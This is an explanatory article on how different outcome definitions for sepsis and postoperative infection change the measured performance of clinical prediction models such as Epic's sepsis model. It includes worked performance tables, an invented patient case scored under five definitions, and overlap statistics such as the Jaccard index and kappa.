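# How the choice of outcome definition changes the measured performance of clinical prediction models

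## What a clinical prediction model is scored against

A clinical prediction model uses data about a patient to estimate how likely the patient is to have a condition now or develop it later. To judge a model, researchers compare its estimates with the known outcomes of a group of patients. The rule that decides which patients count as having had the outcome is the *outcome definition*, and the yes or no it gives each patient is the *outcome label*. Hardly anyone disputes the definition when the outcome is death. But infection, sepsis, anemia and kidney disease each have several definitions in use, which pick out different patients, so a model's measured performance changes when researchers switch definitions.

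The most evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Hospitals try to catch it early because prompt fluids and antibiotics are associated with lower mortality. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, also supplies a model that predicts sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 health care organizations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100, using inputs such as age, vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' assessments and drugs given. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider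 treatment.

The score ranks patients by risk. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The software also does not show whether an alert was right, so someone has to determine, for every hospital stay, whether the patient had sepsis.

### Why researchers have to compute the answer

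For some models, the true outcome is soon available. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant in women already scheduled for surgery. Once the surgeon has removed the tumor, a pathologist can examine it for malignancy.

Sepsis has no such moment, because no single test establishes it. A doctor has to judge that the patient has an infection, that organs are failing, and that the infection is the reason. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) gave 94 physicians the same five written cases, each with the full hospital course. Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One case was deliberately unmistakable septic shock, and on the other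 four kappa was 0.11. Physicians who felt strongly confident in applying the definitions agreed no better than the rest. Only about one in six of the physicians approached replied, most of them from academic hospitals, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The reasons the physicians gave show that they differed over whether the organ trouble was bad enough to count, whether there was an infection at all, and whether the infection had caused the organ trouble. Almost none had misunderstood the definition.

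New diagnostic tests do not avoid this, because their developers have to check them against the same kind of judgment. *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables* compared a blood test with the judgment of a panel of three physicians who had not treated the patients and who had to choose, from selected chart data, between sepsis and inflammation without infection. *Point-of-care LPS-induced TNF-α release testing for early sepsis risk stratification* reports that early sepsis has no universally accepted standard, so it includes a second analysis that counted patients who met either of two consensus definitions.

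Expert panels cannot read tens of thousands of charts, so researchers who want to score a hospital-wide model write a rule that a computer can apply to the hospital record. *Sepsis in silico* lists the record's contents as diagnosis and procedure codes, vital signs, laboratory results, imaging, medications and physicians' notes. A typical rule treats a culture order and antibiotics close together in time as a sign that clinicians suspected infection, and identifies organ dysfunction from laboratory values and vital signs. Other rules rely on the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. Researchers usually check such a rule by chart review, in which clinicians read the full record, though often for only a small sample. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records in a study of 198,494 hospital encounters.

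### The performance measures, from one table

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals without showing the scores to staff, and set the alert threshold at 25. They labeled 1,049 stays as sepsis. An alert during one of those stays counted only if it came in the eight hours before onset, while an alert during any other stay counted regardless of timing. Readers can reconstruct the underlying counts from the published percentages, to within about fifteen stays in the "no sepsis" column.

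| | Sepsis under the label | No sepsis under the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 (alert) | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| Score stayed below 25 (no alert) | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

*Prevalence* is the share of stays that the label counts as cases: 1,049 of 31,951, or 3.3%.

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of cases that triggered an alert, here 650 of 1,049, or 62%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that did not trigger one, here 87.6%.

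*Positive predictive value* (PPV), also called precision, is the share of alerts that fell on cases, here 650 of 4,482 (14.5%). That is about six false alerts for every true one. This measure affects clinicians most directly, because they see an alert before they know the outcome.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table records only whether each score reached 25. If a case and a non-case on the same side of that threshold count as half a success, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, about 0.75. Tuttle and colleagues obtained 0.86 using the full range of scores.

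*AUPRC* is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The table gives one point on that curve, with 62% recall and 14.5% precision. A model that scored patients at random would have an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, 0.033 here, so the same AUPRC can be respectable in one set of patients and poor in another. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the measure, partly for this reason and partly because it leaves out true negatives, but sepsis studies still report it.

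*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 10% risk, about one in ten should have the event. In the table, 14.5% of stays with an alert and 1.5% of stays without one had sepsis under the label. A model that gave the first group a 30% risk would overstate their risk by a factor of about two, however well it ranked the patients. Checking the calibration of Epic's score requires first converting it into a probability.

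*Net benefit* puts a price on false alarms. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and N for all patients, the formula is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where t is the risk at which a clinician would think it worth acting. Choosing t amounts to saying how many false alarms one true alert is worth. At t = 10% the clinician accepts up to nine, and each false alarm costs one ninth of the value of a true alert. The table then gives 0.0203 − 0.0133 = 0.0070, as good as seven true alerts per thousand stays with no false ones. An alert on every patient would score −0.075, and no alerts at all would score zero, so at this exchange rate the model is worth having. A clinician who accepts only four false alarms per true alert (t = 20%) gets −0.0096, and would do better to switch the alert off. The break-even point lies at t = 14.5%, exactly the PPV.

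All of these results depend on which stays the label puts in the left-hand column. If a different rule moves a few hundred stays between columns, the measures can change even though the model and its scores do not.

### Disease, recognition and record

Three things are easily confused when a model is scored on predicting sepsis. The disease is what is happening in the patient's body. Recognition is a clinician's conclusion that the patient has sepsis, together with the orders that follow. The record is the orders, results and codes stored in the database. Researchers would like to score the model against the disease, but the outcome definition relies on the record, and most of the record's information about infection is there because a clinician suspected one.

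One of the cases that Rhee and colleagues used shows how much the three can differ. A patient with a history of heart failure and a suspected pneumonia goes into shock and respiratory failure. Forty-nine percent of the physicians diagnosed severe sepsis or septic shock. Thirty percent chose "none of the above", and one explained that it sounded like shock from a failing heart. On a real ward, physicians who differ this much may well order different tests and drugs. The label would then depend on the physician, and the same patient could be counted in either column of the table.

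This matters most for the patients whom clinicians miss. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their label, which requires cultures and antibiotics, leaves out sepsis that nobody treated. If the model raises an alert for such a patient and staff dismiss it, the alert is counted as a false positive, even though it was correct and arguably of the most valuable kind. The label can also record sepsis where there was none, for example when a doctor gives precautionary antibiotics to a patient whose kidneys are failing for an unrelated reason. A model that correctly gave this patient a low score is then counted as having missed a case.

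Live alerts can also affect the outcome label, because an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility about their own study, in which alerts were live. The effect was probably small there, because sepsis rates after the new model's launch matched earlier ones and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the older version. A hospital with no earlier alert system would have less reason to assume the effect is small.

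Information can also be lost or distorted between the bedside and the dataset, as Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Challenges and recommendations for electronic health records data extraction and preparation*. Nurses and doctors don't record everything they know. They order tests according to the patient's condition and hospital procedure, and staff tend to document more carefully whatever is used in national quality reporting. Engineers can introduce errors when they extract the data, and researchers can add more when they prepare it. In a study of pneumonia, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) report in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* that a simple selection from the records came close to the reference group of patients, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the death rate.

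### The training label and the evaluation label

Developers fit a clinical prediction model to a *training label*, and whoever tests it uses an *evaluation label*. The two labels can come from different definitions of the outcome. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, both came from the same definition. Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's model on Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition, and then scored it against that definition and two others. These were SEP-1, which Medicare uses for hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for surveillance. A low score against a definition the model wasn't trained on could mean that the model is weak, or that it is good at finding a somewhat different group of patients.

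Epic trained the first version of its sepsis model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) reports that researchers there tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, using a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC. They obtained an area under the curve of 63%, while Epic had reported 76% to 83%. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," said Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. He considered a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. The definition may not explain the whole gap, because the Michigan team also had different patients and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already acted.

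Because one model's scores can vary this much, comparing two models needs care. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite sensitivities from 10% to 100% and PPVs from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments. Nobody can rank the alerts from such figures without knowing how much of the spread comes from the models, the patients and the labels. Researchers can remove part of the difficulty by scoring both models on the same patients against the same label. If experts dispute that label, however, the higher-scoring model may be better at predicting sepsis or better at predicting whom doctors will culture and treat.

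## How broad and strict definitions are built from hospital records

To label thousands of hospital stays automatically, researchers must decide what counts as evidence of infection and of organ damage, how close together the two must occur, and which patients to exclude. A broad definition accepts weaker evidence than a strict one and selects more patients. A definition can be strict about infection and lenient about timing, so the common definitions cannot be ranked in a single order from broadest to strictest.

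### Evidence of infection

A single antibiotic order is the weakest evidence of infection a researcher can use. Surgeons give antibiotics to prevent infection, and emergency doctors often start them before they know what is wrong, so a definition based on one order includes many patients who never had an infection. Most researchers therefore also require a culture, a test in which the laboratory tries to grow microbes from blood, urine or another body fluid.

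Sepsis-3 studies use the definition of suspected infection from *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (Seymour, Liu and colleagues, 2016), which analyzed 1.3 million encounters at 12 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The definition required both an antibiotic and a culture. If the antibiotic came first, staff had to take the culture within 24 hours, and if the culture came first, a doctor had to order the antibiotic within 72 hours. The culture did not have to be positive. Under this rule, 11% of encounters had suspected infection, and 4% of those patients died in the hospital.

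The Adult Sepsis Event is stricter. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) applied the criteria behind it to 2.9 million adult stays at 409 hospitals. The patient must have a blood culture, since other cultures don't count, and at least four days of newly started antibiotics, including an intravenous one. The four-day minimum excludes patients whose doctors started antibiotics as a precaution and stopped them after 48 to 72 hours, when the culture results came back. Patients who die, or leave for a hospice or another hospital, can qualify with fewer days. These criteria selected 14.6% of stays, a larger share than the looser rule selected in Pennsylvania, probably because Seymour and colleagues counted all emergency department encounters and Rhee and colleagues counted almost only admitted patients. The death rate among the selected patients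 was 7.7%, nearly twice the rate in Pennsylvania.

Relaxing one requirement within the same hospitals gives a cleaner comparison. When Rhee and colleagues accepted a culture of any body fluid, the share of stays with sepsis rose from 6.0% to 7.1%, and the death rate in those stays fell from 15.0% to 14.0% because the broader rule added patients who were, on average, less ill.

A positive culture is much stronger evidence, but few patients have one. At the hospitals that reported culture results, 17.2% of the patients with sepsis had a positive blood culture at any time in their stay. Requiring one would exclude about five of every six cases.

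Other researchers rely on doctors' notes. In *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS for predicting adverse outcomes of patients*, Finkelsztein, Jones and colleagues (2017) required a note from the attending physician that infection was suspected, followed by treatment. Physicians who later reviewed the charts judged that 133 of the 152 patients (88%) had been infected. All 152 were ill enough to need intensive care, so this definition would probably be less accurate on an ordinary ward.

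Hospital staff assign billing codes after discharge. The two best-known rules for identifying sepsis from these codes are the Angus rule and the Martin rule. The Angus rule requires one code for an infection and another for organ dysfunction, but neither code has to mention sepsis. The Martin rule requires a code that names sepsis or septicemia, an older term for infection in the bloodstream.

The most thorough method is chart review, in which clinicians read a patient's record and decide whether the outcome occurred. Their definitions can also be broad or strict. Reviewers in the 409-hospital study counted both "definite" and "possible" infections. An infection was definite if the patient had a matching illness and a positive culture or scan, and possible if the treating team had presumed an infection, treated it and found no other explanation.

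### Evidence of organ damage

Sepsis-3 measures organ damage with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six systems from 0 to 4: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A patient meets the organ damage criterion when the total score rises by at least two points. Many patients arrive with no earlier test results, and researchers usually assume that their earlier score was zero.

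Assuming a baseline SOFA score of zero can create sepsis cases. For example, a man whose kidneys have worked badly for years may normally have two SOFA points. He comes in with a mild urinary infection. A researcher who can see his old blood tests will find that his score has not risen and that he does not have sepsis, but one who assumes a baseline of zero will count him as a case.

*Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* checked a record-based sepsis rule against 500 charts. When the rule used patients' pre-hospital SOFA scores, it had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 99%. Without those scores, sensitivity rose to 95% but specificity fell to 73%, so the rule wrongly labeled more than a quarter of the patients without sepsis as having it.

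The Adult Sepsis Event replaces SOFA with a short list, and one item is enough:

- a newly started vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure
- newly started mechanical ventilation
- a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, or a halving of the estimated filtration rate
- bilirubin, a marker of liver trouble, that has doubled to at least 2.0 mg/dL
- a platelet count that has at least halved, to below 100,000 per microliter
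- lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, of at least 2.0 mmol/L

Rhee and colleagues chose most of these thresholds to match a rise of about two SOFA points. They left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, because most patients had no score. They also left out vital signs because some hospital systems do not store them and because they can change briefly for harmless reasons.

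For an infection present on admission, the baseline is the patient's best value during the whole stay. A creatinine of 2.4 that falls to 1.1 by the sixth day therefore counts as a doubling and meets the kidney criterion. If the kidneys never recover and creatinine stays at 2.4, the baseline is also 2.4, so the patient does not meet the criterion despite lasting damage.

The lactate criterion has a different problem, because it depends on how often doctors order the test. The researchers treated missing laboratory results as normal, so patients could meet the criterion only if someone had measured their lactate. Doctors ordered the test increasingly often between 2009 and 2014. Sepsis incidence rose by 3.5% a year over that period when the definition included lactate, but without it the estimated change was 0.6% a year and not statistically significant.

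### Time windows and exclusions

Seymour and colleagues set the onset of infection at the first culture or antibiotic, whichever came first, and looked for organ damage from 48 hours before that to 24 hours after. They started the window early because organs can begin to fail before anyone suspects an infection. They also tested windows as narrow as three hours on either side. A wider window catches more real cases, but it also picks up more unrelated abnormalities.

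The Adult Sepsis Event counts time in calendar days. The first antibiotic day and the organ damage must both fall within two days of the day of the blood culture, a five-day window. When antibiotics come before the culture, this is looser than Sepsis-3, which allows only 24 hours between them. For example, a patient who starts antibiotics on Monday morning and has a first blood culture on Wednesday morning can meet the Adult Sepsis Event but not Sepsis-3.

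Most exclusions are for illness the patient already had. The kidney item does not apply to patients with end-stage kidney disease. A vasopressor or ventilator counts only if the patient had none the day before, and an antibiotic only if the patient had not received it in the previous two days. Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping*, went further by adapting the Adult Sepsis Event to account for patients' other conditions.

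### One patient under five rules

This invented case illustrates how these choices combine. A 74-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a cough and shortness of breath. Her temperature is 37.4°C, her white cell count is normal, and she is breathing 24 times a minute. Her heart rate is 84, partly because she takes a drug that slows it. Staff take a blood culture at 10:00 and start intravenous antibiotics at 11:30. Her blood oxygen is low enough for two SOFA points, but she needs only an oxygen mask. Her lactate is 1.7, and her creatinine falls from 1.6 to 1.0 mg/dL within three days. She has pneumonia, takes antibiotics for six days and goes home. Her discharge summary lists pneumonia and acute kidney injury and does not mention sepsis.

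Under Sepsis-3 she is a case. The culture and the antibiotic came 90 minutes apart, and her SOFA score rose by at least two.

SEP-1 keeps an older definition of sepsis, which requires signs of inflammation as well as organ dysfunction. *Discharge diagnoses versus medical record review in the identification of community-acquired sepsis* (Wang, Addis and colleagues, 2015) lists the usual signs as a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 38.3°C or below 36°C, fast breathing (more than 20 breaths a minute) or low carbon dioxide in the blood, and an abnormal white cell count. The older definition requires two of these signs, and she has only the fast breathing, so she is not a case.

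The patient meets the infection criteria of the Adult Sepsis Event but not the organ dysfunction criteria. Her creatinine was 1.6 times its best value, short of the required doubling. Her lactate was below 2.0 mmol/L, and she needed neither a ventilator nor a vasopressor.

A patient coded for pneumonia and acute kidney injury meets the Angus rule for sepsis, because pneumonia is an infection and acute kidney injury is an organ dysfunction. She doesn't meet the Martin rule, because she has no code for sepsis itself.

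| Definition | Evidence of infection | Evidence of organ damage | Made for | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Antibiotic plus a culture of any body fluid, within 24 or 72 hours | SOFA rise of two or more | Bedside and research use | Case |
| SEP-1 | Suspected infection plus signs of inflammation | Organ dysfunction | Medicare quality reporting | Not a case |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Blood culture plus four days of antibiotics | Any one item on its own list | Surveillance | Not a case |
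| Angus codes | A code for infection | A code for organ dysfunction | Counting cases in billing data | Case |
| Martin codes | A code naming sepsis or septicemia | None | Counting cases in billing data | Not a case |

Small changes to her record would reverse some of these answers. With a lactate of 2.1, she would meet the Adult Sepsis Event, but her SOFA score would stay the same because it does not include lactate. If the doctor had written "sepsis due to pneumonia", she would count as a case under the Martin rule. A temperature of 38.1°C would count as a sign of inflammation under the 38°C fever threshold used by Finkelsztein and colleagues, but not under the 38.3°C threshold used by Wang and colleagues.

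The design of each definition largely follows from its purpose. The CDC distributes its rule to hospitals in the *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* for tracking sepsis over time and across sites, where consistency matters more than speed. Doctors could not use the rule on the day of admission because it depends on whether antibiotics continue for four days and on the patient's best creatinine, neither of which is known yet. The Sepsis-3 task force looked for criteria associated with bad outcomes. Among intensive care patients with suspected infection, SOFA predicted death in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for the inflammation signs.

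The choice of definition also greatly changes the number of cases. In the hospitals that Rhee and colleagues used to study trends, 65,176 cases in 2014 had codes naming severe sepsis or septic shock, while 145,236 met the criteria behind the Adult Sepsis Event. Counting cases with either the explicit codes or Angus-style pairs of codes gave 272,679, more than four times the first figure.

### How well the rules match chart review

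For a chart review, researchers draw one random sample from the stays a rule selects and another from the stays it leaves out. Iwashyna, Odden and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Patients With Severe Sepsis Using Administrative Claims*, did this for the Angus rule with 92 stays that it selected and 19 that it left out. Hospital physicians reviewed the charts and judged that 70.7% of the selected patients had severe sepsis. The rule's estimated sensitivity was 50.4%, with a confidence interval from 14.8% to 85.7%. Each of the 19 charts represented about a thousand of the 20,142 stays the rule left out, so a different judgment on one chart could have changed the estimate substantially.

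Two other code rules in that study had high PPVs but found fewer than 20% of cases. Álvaro-Meca, Jiménez-Sousa and colleagues (2018), in *Epidemiological trends of sepsis in the twenty-first century (2000–2013)*, cite a sensitivity of 16.8% and a PPV of 97.6% for the Martin rule, which means that almost all the patients it selects have sepsis but it misses about five in six cases.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller contrast in 379 hospital stays for serious infection. The Martin rule had a sensitivity of 27.6% and a PPV of 78.2% for sepsis, and the Angus rule had a sensitivity of 42.6% and a PPV of 58.4% for severe sepsis. In-hospital mortality was 25.5% among patients selected by the Martin rule and 10.3% among those identified by the reviewers. Doctors are presumably more likely to write "sepsis" when a patient is gravely ill, so a model trained on such codes learns to find the sickest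 cases.

Billing codes miss some diagnoses that doctors have recorded. In *Use of physician billing claims to identify infections in children*, Hwee, Sung and colleagues (2018) compared the codes with the family doctor's written diagnosis, so disagreement about the diagnosis did not affect the results. The codes found only 74% of infections. Ontario's billing system accepted one diagnosis per service, and sensitivity was 79% when the doctor had recorded a single diagnosis but 61% when there were several.

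The way hospitals assign diagnosis codes also changes over time. Among patients who met the clinical criteria in the 409-hospital study, the share with an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% in 2009 to 30.5% in 2014. Over those years, sepsis incidence rose by 10.3% a year when measured by explicit codes but barely rose when measured by the clinical criteria. Developers who train a model on old codes and test it on newer ones may therefore be using two different labels under the same name.

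Rules that use clinical data find more cases than diagnosis codes do. Rhee and colleagues had physicians judge 510 charts against Sepsis-3 without knowing which patients the surveillance criteria had selected. The criteria had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a PPV of 70.4%. Explicit sepsis codes had a similar PPV, 75.2%, but a sensitivity of 32.3%. The criteria missed 13 cases, most often patients with low oxygen who were not on a ventilator, and none of the 13 died. Most of the 57 false positives were patients whose doctors had at first suspected an infection that the reviewers ruled out, or patients whose organ dysfunction scored fewer than two SOFA points, typically a raised lactate alone.

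For the same rule and patients, the PPV rose to 87.9% when the researchers relaxed the standard to accept a clinically suspected infection with organ damage at the rule's own thresholds. A reported PPV of 70% or 88% is hard to interpret without knowing which standard the reviewers used.

Churpek and colleagues (2021), in *Determining the Electronic Signature of Infection in Electronic Health Record Data*, tested only the infection part of the definitions. They used 5,215 admissions to six Illinois hospitals, and 27.5% of the admissions involved an infection. The table converts their percentages into counts for 1,000 such admissions, 275 of them with an infection.

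| Infection rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Infections found | Wrongly labeled infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (culture plus antibiotic) | 81% | 89% | 223 | 80 |
| Angus codes | 77% | 90% | 212 | 73 |
| Rhee (four days of antibiotics) | 52% | 97% | 143 | 22 |

Requiring four days of antibiotics removes 58 false cases per 1,000 admissions but also loses 80 real ones. Someone studying the biology of infection may prefer the cleaner group, while someone testing an early warning system would lose many of the patients the system should find. The sensitivities are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers assumed that patients who had no blood culture, no antibiotic order, and no infection code followed by death had no infection.

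Henry and colleagues checked sepsis definitions against billing codes for 233,252 encounters in Maryland. Their adjusted rule selected 91% of the patients with a sepsis code, and 32% of the patients it selected had one. At about the same sensitivity, 12% of the patients selected by SEP-1 and 7% of those selected by Sepsis-3 had a sepsis code. Many confirmed cases have no sepsis code, so the other 93% of Sepsis-3 cases cannot all be counted as false. The physicians' review, which confirmed sepsis in 79% of the cases they read, is better evidence for the adjusted rule.

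### How far reviewers agree with each other

Chart review depends on judgment, and the survey of 94 physicians described earlier found a kappa of only 0.29 for diagnosing sepsis. Reviewers in validation studies agree more. In *Retrospective identification of infection in the emergency department*, two physicians who judged infection independently had a kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.70 for severe sepsis in the study by Iwashyna and colleagues, 0.83 for sepsis in Hong Kong, and 0.92 for serious infection in Wang and colleagues' study. Written instructions and practice probably explain part of the difference. What reviewers are asked also matters, since it is easier to agree that a patient has a serious infection than that the infection damaged an organ.

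A kappa is easier to understand as a rate of confirmation. If two reviewers each call a share p of patients cases, the second will confirm this share of the first one's cases:

share confirmed = p + kappa × (1 − p)

When two reviewers agree with a kappa of 0.58, the second confirms 79% of the first one's cases if half the patients are cases, but only 62% if one in ten is. With a kappa of 0.83, the second confirms about 92% and 85%, respectively. So a rule with a PPV of 70% may match a reviewer roughly as well as another physician would. No rule can be shown to agree with the reviewers much better than they agree with each other. The Hong Kong reviewers sensibly settled their differences by discussion, but the final label no longer shows which cases were doubtful.

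The emergency department study also compared doctors' behavior at the time with written infection criteria adapted from the CDC. Agreement was lower (kappa 0.41) than between those criteria and the reviewing physicians (0.59). Rules built from cultures and antibiotics rely on the doctors' behavior. Reviewers are not fully independent of it either, because they may find little in the chart to suggest an infection that the treating team never considered.

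### The new organ score

The definitions also change over time. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) presents the first update of SOFA in about 30 years, using data from 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. According to *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, the main changes are newer drugs and devices for supporting organs, new cut-offs that follow the risk of death, and substitute measurements for when the usual ones are missing.

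SOFA and SOFA-2 predict death about equally well. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites AUROCs of 0.77 for SOFA and 0.79 for SOFA-2. But a sepsis label depends on whether each patient's score rises by two points. SOFA-2 is higher than SOFA in 11% of patients and lower in others, so switching scores will change who is labeled as having sepsis.

The new score, SOFA-2, has not yet changed the definition of sepsis. In July 2026, *An exploratory study evaluating the predictive capacity of the CALLY index* still used Sepsis-3 as the definition and described SOFA-2 as a proposed update. For now, two studies can both report a "Sepsis-3" label but compute it from different versions of the SOFA score, so studies need to state which version they used.

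### The same ladder for infections after surgery

In *Automated Identification of Postoperative Infections to Allow Prediction and Surveillance*, van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 147 studies and found 75 ways of identifying infections after surgery. They graded each method by the mildest infection it would count, using the Clavien-Dindo scale, which ranks surgical complications by the treatment they need.

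| Mildest infection counted | What it takes | Example in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | Signs of infection, with no specific treatment required | Several automatic rules for surgical-site infection |
| Grade 2 | Treatment with drugs, such as antibiotics | A prediction model for surgical-site infection |
| Grade 3a | A procedure without general anesthesia | Another prediction model for surgical-site infection |
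| Grade 3b | A procedure under general anesthesia | A prediction model for abdominal infection or leakage |

A patient whose wound turns red and heals with antibiotic tablets counts as a case at the first two grades but not at the higher ones. If a surgeon drains the wound under local anesthetic, the patient also counts at grade 3a. Hospitals where surgeons drain wounds readily will record more grade 3a infections than hospitals where surgeons wait, even if the wounds are the same.

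The rules also differ in the data they need. About 45% of the 75 methods used doctors' free-text notes, which are harder for a computer to process than laboratory values. Every definition of hospital-acquired infection in general needed these notes. When researchers compared fully automatic rules with chart review, sensitivity ranged from 79% to 96% and specificity from 81% to 96%, but positive predictive value (PPV) was lower, from 31% to 76%.

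Differences in prevalence explain much of that gap. Between 6.5% and 25% of surgical patients develop an infection within 30 days. A rule with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 38% at the lower rate and 75% at the higher one, so the same rule can look poor in one hospital and acceptable in another.

van der Meijden and colleagues concluded that no evidence yet supports fully automatic labeling from structured data alone. Most developers of prediction models have not tried it. Of the 116 prediction studies in the review, 108 used labels that people had assigned by hand, at an estimated cost of 1.5 full-time staff per 10,000 admissions. Four did not report how they had decided which patients were infected.

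## How far the patient groups selected by different definitions overlap

The rules described so far select groups of very different sizes from the same hospital records, but the smaller group is not necessarily contained in the larger one. If it is, switching from the broad definition to the strict one only removes cases, and any change in a model's score can be traced to the removed patients. Otherwise, the switch removes some cases and adds others, and two studies of "sepsis" may be about largely different people.

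### Measuring overlap

*Comparison of Sepsis Definitions as Automated Criteria* (2021) applied several sepsis definitions to 286,759 hospital stays of adult, non-surgical patients at one large hospital in St. Louis. Sepsis-3 selected 21,550 stays, the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) selected 12,494, and 7,763 stays met both. Of the remaining stays, 13,787 met only Sepsis-3, 4,731 met only ASE, and 260,478 met neither.

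| | ASE case | Not an ASE case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 case | 7,763 | 13,787 | 21,550 |
| Not a Sepsis-3 case | 4,731 | 260,478 | 265,209 |
| Total | 12,494 | 274,265 | 286,759 |

The simplest measure of overlap is the share of each group that also meets the other definition. The 7,763 cases that meet both definitions make up 36% of the 21,550 Sepsis-3 cases and 62% of the 12,494 ASE cases. Either share alone could mislead, because a small group can lie almost entirely inside a large one while covering little of it.

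Of the cases that meet ASE, 38% do not meet Sepsis-3, even though ASE requires more evidence of infection. One reason is that the two definitions use different criteria for organ damage. For example, a creatinine that doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 mg/dL meets the ASE kidney criterion but earns no SOFA points. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* also points out that the ASE criteria for the heart and lungs depend on treatment, which favors patients who are eligible for aggressive care and have access to an intensive care unit. A patient with failing lungs who declines a ventilator can therefore meet Sepsis-3 but not ASE.

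The *Jaccard index* combines both directions in one number. It divides the cases that the two rules share by all the cases that either rule selects:

Jaccard = 7,763 / (7,763 + 13,787 + 4,731) = 0.30

A value of 1 would mean identical groups. Because the groups differ in size, the index could not have exceeded 0.58 here (12,494 / 21,550), even if every ASE case had also met Sepsis-3. The size difference therefore explains part of the gap between the index and 1, and the 4,731 ASE cases that did not meet Sepsis-3 explain the rest.

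Raw agreement, the share of stays that both rules classify the same way, is 93.5%. This makes the overlap look much larger because 97% of the stays on which the rules agree are ones that neither selected, mostly patients nobody would have thought septic. A rule that never labeled anyone septic would agree with ASE on 95.6% of stays, more than Sepsis-3 does.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two unrelated rules that selected 7.5% and 4.4% of stays would both say yes for 0.3% of stays and both say no for 88.5%, which makes 88.8% agreement by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the rules actually fill:

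kappa = (0.935 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) = 0.42

When nearly everyone is a case, kappa can be low even if two definitions select mostly the same patients. *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units* covers 618 patients with suspected infection in 22 intensive care units. Of these, 530 met Sepsis-2, a definition from 2001, and 569 met Sepsis-3. Both definitions selected 501 patients, so the Jaccard index is 0.84, but kappa is only 0.21. With just 20 patients outside both groups, chance alone would produce 80% agreement, so each disagreement lowers kappa sharply. Reading the two statistics together, alongside the group sizes, is safer.

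Some sepsis studies report a third statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire vary together. For two yes-or-no labels that agree better than chance, alpha is always higher than kappa. When the two rules select similar shares of patients, alpha is roughly 2 × kappa / (1 + kappa). The St. Louis counts give an alpha of 0.60 and a kappa of 0.42.

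### Different totals, similar totals and different patients

Johnson (2018) published the code and data for a comparison of sepsis definitions in intensive care patients at a Boston teaching hospital, covering 11,791 first admissions. Sepsis-3 selected 49.1% of them, the CDC's surveillance criteria 31.9%, the Angus codes 28.6%, the Martin codes 14.7%, a Medicare method 11.0%, and explicit codes for severe sepsis or septic shock 9.0%. The largest group was more than five times the size of the smallest, so the Jaccard index for those two could be at most 0.18, even if the larger group contained every patient in the smaller.

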